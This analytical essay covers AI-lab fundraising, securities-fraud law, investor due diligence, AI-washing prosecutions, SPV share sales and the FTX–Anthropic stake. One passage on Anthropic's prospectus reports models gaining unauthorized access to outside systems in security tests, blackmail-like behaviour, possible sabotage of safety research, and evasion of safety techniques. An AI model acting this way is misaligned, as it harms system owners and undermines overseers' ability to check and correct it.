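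However, warnings also invite regulation and alarm some customers, which a pure advertiser would avoid. Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Anthropic had also closed its $65 billion funding round before it published the June warning, which weakens the timing argument. The warning could have helped the public offering but not that round.

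Anthropic has also lost business over limits on how customers may use its models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to allow the American military unrestricted lawful use of them, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for a principle. It is weaker evidence about the extinction warnings, since a company could hold firm views on surveillance and still exaggerate the power of its models.

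I think the advertising theory is right about one effect of the warnings but mostly unproven as an explanation of why people give them. An investor can take a warning seriously without paying more for the shares. The Miami Herald passes on advice to value a laboratory under separate scenarios, including a pause and a forced stop. If a laboratory has a 70% chance of uninterrupted progress and a value of $1 trillion, a 20% chance of a pause and a value of $600 billion, and a 10% chance of a forced stop and a value of $100 billion, its expected value is $830 billion.

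### Five kinds of claim

American law treats a claim differently depending on what kind of statement it is. The examples in the table come from Anthropic, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Fortune, Ortutay and Rijo, 2026).

| Kind of claim | Example | When it can break the law |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over a year | It is false, or true but misleading because of what the company left out |
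| Measured result | Claude writes more than 80% of merged code | The same, and the missing information is often how someone did the measuring |
| Forecast | Anthropic may "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI | The speaker did not believe it, or hid facts that undermined it |
| Opinion | Frontier AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment" | The speaker did not hold it, or it implies facts that are untrue |
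| Vague praise | Anthropic is a "deeply values-driven organization" | Rarely, because it is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on |

The main anti-fraud rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, which covers private funding rounds as well as trading on an exchange. It forbids untrue statements of material fact and half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they omit a material fact. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate this part of the rule. An honest mistake does not violate the rule either, because whoever brings the case must show that the speaker meant to deceive or, under lower-court rulings, was reckless. Investors who sue must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

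A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts consider both the probability of an uncertain event and its size. Venture investors price a laboratory in much the same way. Suppose a faked experiment leads an investor to believe that a laboratory has a 5% chance of success instead of 1%. Failure is still by far the most likely outcome, but the stake in the earlier example now appears to be worth $2 billion instead of $0.4 billion, so the lie would almost certainly be material.

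A measured result can be accurate and still mislead. The share of code that Claude writes can overstate its share of the engineering work, since choosing what to build and checking the result may take people longer than typing. A benchmark score means less if the company picked the best of many attempts or trained the model on the questions.

The leading case on **opinions** is *Omnicare* (2015), about a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it proves wrong. An opinion can still create liability if it contains a false fact. "We believe our model is the safest because an outside laboratory tested it" is false if no outside laboratory did. An opinion can also mislead by leaving out facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct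 is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that says "we believe our system is safe to release" may mislead investors if it never tested the system, or if its own safety team had objected. The laboratory does not have to mention every fact that points the other way. *Omnicare* concerned the document a company files to sell shares to the public, where investors can sue the company without proving intent. Several appeals courts also apply its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

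In 1995, Congress created a "safe harbor" for forecasts. It can protect a company from private lawsuits if the company identified the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. The safe harbor excludes initial public offerings and companies that do not yet file regular reports with the SEC, so it does not cover OpenAI's forecasts to private investors or the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus. Forecasts that Anthropic makes now, as a listed company, can qualify.

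A company outside the safe harbor still has some defense under an older doctrine that courts developed, called "bespeaks caution". Under it, specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading when an investor reads the two together. A generic warning that AI is risky helps much less. A warning that something *could* happen may itself mislead if it has already happened.

**Vague praise**, which lawyers call puffery, is the safest kind of claim for the company and the least useful to an investor. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that the motto was not legally binding.

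### One pitch, rewritten

Suppose a laboratory tells investors, "Our AI replaces human scientists and will run most drug research by 2029." The laboratory has tested its system on 200 research tasks. The system completed 62 on the first attempt and 124 within five attempts. The laboratory's own staff chose the tasks and graded the answers. Two drug companies are trying the system for free.

The sentence runs a false present fact ("replaces") together with a forecast. It could become any of these:

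- **A measured result:** "Our system completed 62 of 200 research tasks on its first attempt, and 124 with five attempts. We chose the tasks and graded the answers ourselves."
- **A forecast:** "If our system keeps improving as fast as it did last year, we expect it to complete 160 of these tasks on its first attempt by 2029. We have only one year of data, and we would need about $2 billion more for computing."
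- **An opinion:** "We believe drug companies will eventually give most early research to systems like ours. None pays for ours yet, though two are running free trials."

All three are still good advertisements. The first would become a half-truth if the laboratory reported only that its system "completed 124 of 200 tasks", because investors would probably assume that the system had one attempt at each task. The forecast includes its assumptions, so an investor who doubts that the pace will continue can work out a different number. The second sentence of the opinion is its most important, because without it an investor might mistake the founder's confidence for evidence of paying customers.

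### Danger in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's IPO filing described the company's risks to investors at unusual length. Its risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

Its most quoted passage warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic acknowledges that people at the company share this concern. It also warns that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. The judgment-proof problem described earlier would then apply to the company's insurers as well.

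Some of the warnings describe things that have already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests, and that models including its own had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. These disclosures are more useful to an investor than the general warning about humanity, because they show which safeguards have failed.

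Anthropic tells investors that its models increasingly do its AI research, including safety research. If a model used inside the company had harmful aims, it could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models. Anthropic adds that its ability to measure whether models behave as intended "may decline", because the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. In an amendment on November 2, it wrote that it might soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Eight days later, it reported in another amendment that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

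Anthropic also hopes to make money from faster research. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors who buy the shares are therefore paying for this process, which Anthropic describes as a danger.

The prospectus also prepares investors for decisions that reduce profits. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the company's duty as a public benefit corporation to weigh more than stockholders' returns. Rijo reports one such cost, a $2 billion non-cash charge in the third quarter for a donation matching program. Without it, the $567 million operating loss would have been an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But the company has wide freedom to judge whether it is serving the public. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told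 the Associated Press, in the article ABC News carried, that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

Mowshowitz mainly criticizes Anthropic for playing down the danger. He finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and understates how much it would give up for safety, so as to sound like a normal company. Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The phrase "could pose" is mild for odds that high, since it would also be true of a one-in-a-million risk.

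Before the filing, the news site The State of AI had predicted a problem of this kind. Risk factors warn investors that they might lose money, and the site argued that lawyers could call extinction either the most material risk ever filed or a category error. If the company understated the risk, its filing would contradict a senior safety researcher's public statements. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* also noted an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the risk is more than 10%. Under the *Basic* test, a 10% chance of losing everything is plainly material. Anthropic could answer that its leaders' estimates are public, and so already part of the total mix of information. That may be a good legal defense, but an ordinary reader of the prospectus would still have to find the number elsewhere.

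Chakravorti also complains that Anthropic discloses how AI could hurt its shareholders but not how its products could hurt everyone else. He notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". A prospectus is meant to inform investors, which partly explains the omissions. Still, Anthropic could include a serious account of those harms in the periodic report it must give its stockholders as a public benefit corporation.

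The Miami Herald had suggested testing the June warning by checking whether the language about slowing down still appeared in the prospectus's risk factors. Mowshowitz considered the result mixed. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. The test is imperfect because lawyers add warnings to protect the company from lawsuits, so a warning in the prospectus may reflect only legal caution.

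### When bold forecasts come true

A claim about AI that sounds absurd can turn out to be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months to arrive.

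| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
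| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, surveyed in 2024) | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests, but he gave the mathematics breakthrough only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". An investor who rejected every claim that sounded like fantasy would have missed the chance to invest in one of the most valuable technologies of the period.

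Optimistic forecasts do worse on other scorecards. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions. The misses include Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would write 90% of code. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and Amodei's miss fits Todd's rule fairly well, since AI's share of the code written at Anthropic had passed 80% by June 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded their own aggressive scenario and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later raised to about 75%.

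Todd's results mostly concern the whole field, but an investor buys shares in one company. A laboratory that correctly predicts AI will soon do advanced mathematics can still be wrong that its own system will do it first. His results also cover a period when progress was unusually fast.

Delay matters more to an investor than to a forecaster. Suppose a laboratory has enough cash for 12 months and promises a breakthrough in six months. If the breakthrough takes 18 months, the prediction is nearly right by Todd's standard, but the laboratory runs out of money six months before the breakthrough happens.

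## Checking the claims and detecting fraud

A company may give its investors a wrong number through bad luck, carelessness or dishonesty. The investors lose the same amount in each case, but the founder can go to prison only for dishonesty.

### Fraud, error and failure

Fraud in a share sale means misleading investors about something material, either knowingly or recklessly. The SEC, unlike investors who sue, does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money because of it. (Forecasts and opinions follow the special rules described earlier.)

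Suppose a laboratory raises money in March by claiming that its system completes 80% of research tasks. By December, customers find that it completes only 30% of theirs.

| What was true in March | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| The system did complete 80% of the test tasks, but customers' tasks turned out to be harder | Business failure |
| An engineer had accidentally trained the system on the test questions, and nobody had noticed | Error |
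| The laboratory had said only that it expected to reach 80% by December, and believed it | Optimism |
| Staff had measured 30%, and the founder knew this while telling investors 80% | Fraud |

An honest error becomes fraud if the founder learns about the training data and quotes 80% to the next investor anyway. Emails and internal dashboards are important evidence because they show what the founder knew and when.

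The SEC can also bring civil cases over carelessness. The SEC (2026) alleged in a complaint that the start-up GenesisAI and its founder had "negligently" misrepresented revenue projections, valuation and customer demand. *SEC Settles Charges for Defrauding Investors in “AI Washing” Scheme* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) describes a settlement in which the SEC said that a board member of the investment firm Rimar "should have known" about false statements. An investor who takes a board seat may therefore take on a duty to check what the company tells later investors.

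Similar allegations can lead to very different outcomes. White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* compares the criminal charges over the shopping app Nate with a similar case that the SEC had settled four months earlier. The SEC treated the earlier case as negligence and imposed no fine.

### A checking procedure

An investor can check a laboratory's main claims in six steps. A warning sign at any step may have an innocent explanation, so one bad result is a reason to ask more questions before accusing anyone.

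| Step | Sign of trouble | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the system on new tasks | It does far worse than on the company's own tests | The tasks are outside what the system was built for |
| 2. Look for hidden human labor | Answers slow down at night or when many tasks arrive together | Servers are overloaded, or people handle a few rare cases |
| 3. Reconcile revenue with contracts and bank records | Reported sales never arrive as cash | Customers pay late |
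| 4. Verify computing use | Bills are too small for the training run the company describes | The company had free credits or owns its chips |
| 5. Interview departed staff | People who left at different times describe the same false number | They hold a grudge, or their information is old |
| 6. Check who owns the technology | A founder, university or former employer holds key rights | Someone forgot to sign the transfer papers |

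For the first step, the investor should write the tasks shortly before the test and keep them from the company. A small number of tasks is enough to expose a large exaggeration. If a system really succeeds 95% of the time, it has about a one in 400 chance of failing five or more of 20 tasks, provided the new tasks are as hard as the ones the claim is based on.

The investor should run the test questions through an ordinary customer account that the company can't link to an investor. The SEC alleges that Nate's engineers processed orders by hand during investor demonstrations (Nisli, 2026). Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* reports that the founder also allegedly gave investors' own orders priority so they would go smoothly. A laboratory could also cheat by secretly passing the questions to a rival's better model. Running the system on a computer with no internet connection rules out both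 tricks.

Investors can use simple arithmetic to check whether people are secretly doing work that a company credits to its AI. Suppose an app handles 10,000 orders a day and a person needs three minutes for each. Doing them all by hand would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. If the company pays 60 contractors a day for "quality control", they could be doing nearly all the work. The investor should ask for the share of orders that the system finished without human help and the raw logs behind that figure.

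To verify revenue, an investor needs documents from someone other than the founder. The investor can ask the bank to send statements directly, choose which customers to call, and find their phone numbers independently. The founder of Joonko, a hiring start-up described below, answered an investor's request for bank statements with a forgery.

Investors can estimate a company's computing use more easily than most things it keeps secret. Training a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days takes 21.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $43 million at $2 an hour. A company that says it did this but paid cloud providers only $4 million needs to explain the difference. It may have received credits, or it may have adapted a model that someone else trained, which is legitimate unless it told investors that it had built the model from scratch. The cloud provider can confirm the usage if the company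 gives permission.

Former employees may know that a demonstration was staged or that a customer never paid. The investor should find them independently, because a company will recommend the ones who left happily. If they know of no fraud, that is only weak evidence that none occurred. Prosecutors say most of Nate's employees did not know its automation rate. Departures alone are also weak evidence of fraud, since rivals pay AI researchers enormous sums to move.

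The last step is to check that the company has the legal rights it needs to its technology, which matters even if everything else it has told the investor is true. Founders often begin their work at a university or a previous employer, which may own the result. A lawyer should confirm that each important contributor has transferred their rights to the company and that the licenses for outside models and data allow commercial use.

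Whether these checks are worth their cost depends on the size of the investment. Suppose they cost $500,000 and would catch half of all frauds, and the company has a 2% chance of being a worthless fraud. An investor putting in $1 billion avoids an expected loss of $10 million. One putting in $1 million avoids an expected loss of $10,000, so that investor can sensibly rely on somebody else's checks, but should at least ask the lead investor which of the six steps it carried out.

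### Turning $5 million into $40 million

Revenue is the most tempting number to inflate, because start-ups and investors often talk about "annual recurring revenue" instead of the past year's sales. The term is supposed to mean what current subscriptions will bring in over a year if nobody cancels, but it has no standard accounting definition.

Suppose a start-up received $5 million last year and tells investors that it has $40 million in annual recurring revenue.

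| Source | Received last year | How the company counts it | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subscriptions | $2 million | As received | $2 million |
| A three-month pilot | $0.5 million | The full contract the customer might sign later | $8 million |
| A one-time project in December | $1 million | That month multiplied by 12 | $12 million |
| A December sale to a company the founder owns | $1.5 million | That month multiplied by 12 | $18 million |
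| Total | $5 million | | $40 million |

The start-up received some real money for every line, so a quick look at the bank account would not expose the problem. The contracts would show that the pilot customer is free to leave and that the December project is finished. A closer look at the bank records might also show that the start-up paid the founder's other company $1.6 million for "consulting" two weeks before that company bought $1.5 million of software.

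Only the $2 million is recurring. If investors pay 25 times recurring revenue, the claim makes the company look worth $1 billion instead of $50 million.

Multiplying one month's sales by 12 to get an annual figure is common and can be honest. If sales are growing steadily, the result reflects the company's current size better than last year's total does. It misleads when the month was unusual and the company doesn't say so. A sale to a related company can also be genuine if that company uses the product and investors know about the relationship, much as suppliers now openly fund their own customers.

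The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged* describes an indictment that accused Baba Nadimpalli of misrepresenting revenue, including annual recurring revenue, while raising over $40 million. Investment Executive reported that he later pleaded guilty.

### The main AI start-up cases

The table below includes the main AI fundraising cases that prosecutors or the SEC filed or resolved in 2026. None of these cases involved a frontier laboratory. The companies sold applications or financial schemes, and some had very little AI.

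| Company | Amount raised | Claim | Truth, or what authorities or reports allege | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | Over $40 million | AI completed purchases without people | Alleged: the automation rate was effectively zero | Founder pleaded not guilty |
| Joonko | About $27 million | Some of the world's largest companies were customers | They never were | Founder pleaded guilty, September 2026 |
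| Builder.ai | Over $450 million | About $220 million in sales for 2024 | Reported: about $55 million | Collapsed in 2025 |
| iLearningEngines | Listed on Nasdaq, once worth over $2 billion | Large contracts for its AI training platform | Alleged: "virtually all" customers and revenue were fake | Former chief executive and finance chief indicted, April 2026 |
| PGI Global | About $198 million | An AI platform traded currencies and crypto | The platform did not exist | Founder sentenced to 20 years, February 2026 |
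| GenesisAI | Over $5.3 million | Revenue projections, valuation and customer demand | Alleged: negligent misrepresentations | Settled, August 2026 |

Nate is the clearest case of alleged fraud about the technology itself. The founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app could buy goods on any shopping site "without human intervention". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center completed the purchases, and that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate, calling the figure a trade secret. He had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never worked consistently. If that is right, Nate did set out to automate purchases, and the alleged fraud was telling investors that it had already succeeded.

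A news report exposed Nate's use of human workers in June 2022, and the company failed to close its next round. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers expect the Nate case to be the first over AI claims to test the government's theories in court, because earlier defendants settled or pleaded guilty. The court scheduled a status conference for November 5, 2026.

Joonko said its AI helped employers find job candidates from diverse backgrounds. Its founder, Ilit Raz, invented customers and showed investors fabricated testimonials, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Joonko CEO pleads guilty to $27 million securities fraud*. An investor became suspicious in 2023, after investing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud* says Raz then emailed a bank statement showing an average balance of over $5 million, millions more than the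 real balance, and sent fictitious purchase orders within a week.

Professional investors supplied most of that money. The SEC (2024) complaint describes three venture firms that together invested at least $21.5 million. The largest investor of the three put in at least $12 million in June 2022. The firms would probably have avoided the loss if they had called a few of the well-known companies on Joonko's customer list.

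Builder.ai was a London company that said AI could make building an app almost as easy as ordering a pizza. Bloomberg's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025) reports that American prosecutors asked for its financial statements and customer list shortly before it went bust. The request does not show that anyone was charged. Former employees told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that 700 Indian engineers had not pretended to be the company's AI, contradicting a popular story that spread after the collapse. Builder.ai's founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, faces a separate money-laundering complaint in India, which NeuronFeed says concerns his earlier company Nivio.

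The iLearningEngines indictment is the most important of the 2026 cases about an AI company's business, because the company had listed on a stock exchange. Prosecutors allege "an intricate web of sham contracts", many supposedly worth tens of millions of dollars a year, according to CFO Dive. The US Attorney in Brooklyn said that "the truly artificial part of the defendants' story was iLearning's customers and revenues", The American Bazaar reported. The charges remain allegations.

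PGI Global was a Ponzi scheme marketed as an AI business. It sold "membership" packages with guaranteed returns and paid earlier investors with later investors' money. GenesisAI raised money from more than 4,000 people, an average of about $1,300 each, according to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026). Investors with such small stakes had little reason to pay someone to check the company's claims.

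These cases are mostly about customers and sales. For an investor checking for AI fraud, an accountant would have been more useful than a machine-learning expert at Joonko, SKAEL, Builder.ai and iLearningEngines.

No frontier laboratory is on the list, which is mildly reassuring about OpenAI and Anthropic. Millions of people test the two companies' products every day, and cloud providers that own shares in them can see how much computing they use. Investors in a laboratory with no product or customers have far less to check, and must rely on private tests of its research, computing records and conversations with its staff.

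### Shares sold through SPVs

People who cannot invest in a private laboratory directly sometimes buy into a special purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity set up to hold one investment for several buyers. Many SPVs are legitimate, and venture firms use them to raise extra money for a large round. But the buyer owns part of the SPV rather than shares in the laboratory, and has to trust whoever runs it.

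Some sellers have no shares to sell. Prosecutors accuse Giovanni Pennetta, who managed the investment firm Sestante Capital, of selling millions of dollars' worth of private-company shares that he did not own, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manager Of Investment Firm Charged With Defrauding Investors In “Pre-IPO” Scheme*.

A manager may also hold real shares and misuse the investors' money. In September 2026, the SEC accused Meyer Global Management and its owner of taking at least $1.27 million from funds tied to SpaceX and OpenAI while sending investors false account statements (InvestmentNews, *SEC accuses fund advisor of defrauding SpaceX, OpenAI investors*, 2026). One manager allegedly used fund capital to pay a strip club bill after his card failed (Gerut, *OpenAI, SpaceX investor funds went to strip clubs*, 2026). The SEC did not accuse OpenAI or SpaceX of wrongdoing.

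Hidden markups are harder to notice because the shares exist and may rise in value. Two former chief executives of Linqto, a bankrupt platform that sold access to companies before they went public, now face fraud charges (Kelly, 2026, *Executives of Linqto, bankrupt pre-IPO trading platform, face fraud charges*). Law360's *Linqto Founder Engineered $450M 'Pre-IPO' Fraud, Feds Say* describes the allegation as a $450 million markup scheme.

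Even disclosed fees can take most of a gain, especially when one SPV invests through another. Suppose a buyer puts $1 million into an SPV that takes a 5% fee and passes the rest to a second SPV, which also takes 5%. The second SPV sells exposure to the shares at 25% above what it paid. The buyer's $1 million buys $722,000 of stock. If the stock doubles and each SPV takes 20% of its investors' profit, the buyer ends up with about $1.28 million, a gain of 28%.

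The laboratory may also refuse to recognize the sale. Private companies usually restrict who can acquire their shares, partly so that they know who owns them. In August 2025 OpenAI warned that it would not recognize unauthorized transfers, including some made through SPVs, and that they would "carry no economic value to you". Weeks earlier it had disowned "OpenAI tokens" that the trading app Robinhood gave to European customers. According to press reports in 2025, Anthropic asked the venture firm Menlo Ventures to invest its own funds instead of raising money through an SPV.

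A buyer should ask for the laboratory's written consent to the transfer, proof that the SPV (or whichever entity is at the end of the chain) appears in the share register, and a list of every fee. A seller who says the documents are confidential may be telling the truth, since transfer agreements often are, but the buyer cannot check without seeing them. Buyers have much less reason to take this risk for Anthropic's shares now that the company is listed and anyone with a brokerage account can buy them, but OpenAI's shares remain private.

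### FTX's stake in Anthropic

A laboratory also has to check its investors, because their money may turn out to be stolen. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange FTX and its affiliates put $500 million into Anthropic. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Prosecutors had argued that he used customers' deposits to pay for investments, including the one in Anthropic, though nobody accused Anthropic of knowing this.

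Anthropic sold non-voting shares to FTX. Amodei later said in an interview that he had seen enough warning signs about Bankman-Fried to deny him votes and keep him off the board. When FTX went bankrupt, the managers of its estate took over the shares, with a duty to recover as much money as possible for creditors. If the shares had carried votes and a board seat, managers with a strong incentive to sell quickly and no interest in Anthropic's mission would have gained a say in running the company.

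American bankruptcy law generally lets someone who received money in good faith keep it to the extent that they gave fair value in return. This makes selling equity to a fraudster safer, in this respect, than accepting a gift from one. Anthropic had given shares, so FTX's bankruptcy estate could sell those but had little basis for demanding the cash. Charities that had taken FTX's donations had given nothing in return, and one group, Effective Ventures, agreed to pay back about $27 million.

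By early 2024, dilution had reduced FTX's stake to just under 8%. Some FTX customers objected to a sale, arguing that their money had bought the shares, but withdrew the objection once they had kept the right to claim the proceeds. The estate sold about two thirds of the stake in March for $884 million, with an Abu Dhabi state fund as the largest buyer, and the rest by June for $452 million. The total of about $1.34 billion was 2.7 times what FTX had paid and helped the estate repay customers.

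The estate sold its Anthropic stake early. If dilution in later funding rounds had halved the stake again, it would have been worth roughly $55 billion at the company's offering price in November 2026. But the estate's managers could not reasonably have gambled on that increase with money that customers had already waited more than a year to get back.

An investor's bankruptcy can also put a laboratory's shares in the hands of owners it would not have chosen. While FTX's bankruptcy estate was selling its Anthropic shares, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A laboratory that wants to control who can buy its shares should write transfer restrictions into its contracts before it takes an investor's money. It should also ask where that money comes from, although FTX would have passed a casual check in 2022, when many respected venture firms owned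 part of it.

### Why private-company fraud goes undetected

iLearningEngines operated privately for more than a decade. It listed on Nasdaq in April 2024, and by the end of that August the short seller Hindenburg Research had accused it of inventing its revenue. A short seller makes money when a share price falls, so it has a reason to pay for an investigation. Hardly anyone can do this with a private company's stock.

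Elizabeth Pollman's *Private Company Lies* (2020) argues that the anti-fraud rules already cover private companies but that the market does little to enforce them. Few analysts follow these companies, no short sellers bet against them, and they publish little that an outsider could check. Verity Winship's *Private Company Fraud* (2020) examines the SEC's role in making up for this weak enforcement. That role is controversial because the SEC would be spending public money to protect wealthy funds that chose to invest without full disclosure. But employees paid in stock are also victims, and they have less power than a fund to demand the company's accounts.

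The SEC learns little about a private fundraising round until it receives a complaint. Nisli explains that the company generally files a short notice and that nobody at the agency routinely reviews what it tells investors.

Class actions are also much harder for investors in a private round to bring. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court let investors in actively traded stock rely on a presumption that the market price reflected a company's public lies, so they don't each have to prove they heard them. Investors in a private round have no such market price and must each prove that they relied on what the company said. Quinn Emanuel cites a Cornerstone Research count showing that private lawsuits over AI claims rose from seven in 2023 to 16 in 2025, but such class actions mostly concern listed companies.

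The investors themselves may prefer silence. A venture fund that reports a fraud has to write off its stake, explain the mistake to the people whose money it manages, and risk a reputation for turning on founders. If it says nothing, another investor might buy in at a higher price. (If the fund helps to sell that investor shares while knowing the truth, it may be committing fraud too.)

Most measurements of fraud detection come from large listed companies, where fraud should be easier to detect. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. It studies the clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm whose collapse in 2002 forced them to find new auditors, who examined their books with unusual suspicion. The estimate comes from comparing how much fraud was exposed at these companies and at others.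 An earlier study by the same researchers found that employees, journalists and industry regulators often exposed frauds, while the SEC exposed only 7% of them.

There is no estimate of what share of fraud cases at AI start-ups is detected, so the number of known cases is weak evidence of how common fraud is. Six known cases would mean 18 in total if a third are detected, and 60 if a tenth are.

### Do founder-friendly terms increase fraud?

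A founder who controls the board can withhold accounts, fire a finance chief who asks questions and refuse an investigation. Elizabeth Holmes had voting control of Theranos, a blood-testing company that the SEC said raised more than $700 million through false claims about its machine. She gave up that control when she settled with the SEC. FTX had almost no outside oversight.

Strict investor control can also encourage fraud. Suppose a founder will lose control of the company if it earns less than $10 million this year, and it is on course for $9 million. That founder has a stronger reason to invent $1 million of sales than one whose position is secure. Payments tied to milestones create the same temptation. Founder-friendly terms reduce this motive, but they also make fraud easier to hide.

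Theranos and FTX are a biased sample of companies with powerful founders, because people remember spectacular failures more readily than the many honest companies. Prosecutors allege that fraud at iLearningEngines continued even though it had the directors, auditors and disclosure duties of a listed company.

Comparing known fraud rates could also mislead. Investors with more power are more likely to discover fraud, so more fraud could be detected at investor-controlled companies even if they commit less. Booms complicate the comparison further, because investors competing for deals offer generous terms and also hurry their checks. Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, found that companies going public were more likely to commit fraud when investors were optimistic about their industry, except when optimism was extreme. They linked part of this to changes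 in how closely investors monitored companies.

The evidence supports a narrower worry about founders who can refuse to share information. Joonko's suspicious investor did not need to outvote Raz to uncover the fraud. The investor asked for bank statements and received a forgery, and Raz admitted fabricating data when confronted about the inconsistencies, according to CTech. An investor can let a founder keep every vote and still insist on audited accounts, statements sent directly by the bank and the right to speak to customers.

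## Changing the bargain after the money is in

An investor who checks every claim and negotiates every term may still own something quite different five years later, because the parties to a contract can rewrite it whenever everyone with a right to refuse agrees. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced most of the financial terms it had agreed with its investors, its employees and its own charity since 2019.

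### Why early terms get reopened

Later investors put in far more money than early ones and want shares they can easily value and resell. OpenAI's old structure made that hard, because an investor had to work out who would be paid at each level of profit, and up to what limit. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. The lawyers were defending the change, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty, but SoftBank's contract supports their account.

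Promises made to earlier investors can also block a stock exchange listing. Shares traded on an exchange are identical, but OpenAI's backers owned rights to capped profits from an LLC. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes its purchase as "convertible interest rights", which would become preferred shares only after OpenAI restructured, and common stock if it went public.

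Anyone who can block a change can ask to be paid for agreeing to it. Suppose a laboratory is worth $300 billion under its old contracts and would be worth $400 billion with ordinary shares, and four holders can each block the change. Any split of the extra $100 billion among the four would leave them all better off. But if each holds out for $30 billion, their demands add up to $120 billion and the deal fails. A deadline strengthens the position of whoever would be hurt least by missing it.

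A charity is in a weak position in this kind of bargaining if its directors also run the company, because they may care more about closing the deal than about getting the charity a high price.

### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 close

A recapitalization exchanges existing claims on a company for new ones. OpenAI published its first plan for one on December 27, 2024. Its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and the PBC would run and control the business. The nonprofit would receive shares "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors" and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. As Fortune (2024) pointed out, it would no longer control the company.

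Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review that October, after news of the plan leaked. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked OpenAI how it would transfer assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to step in.

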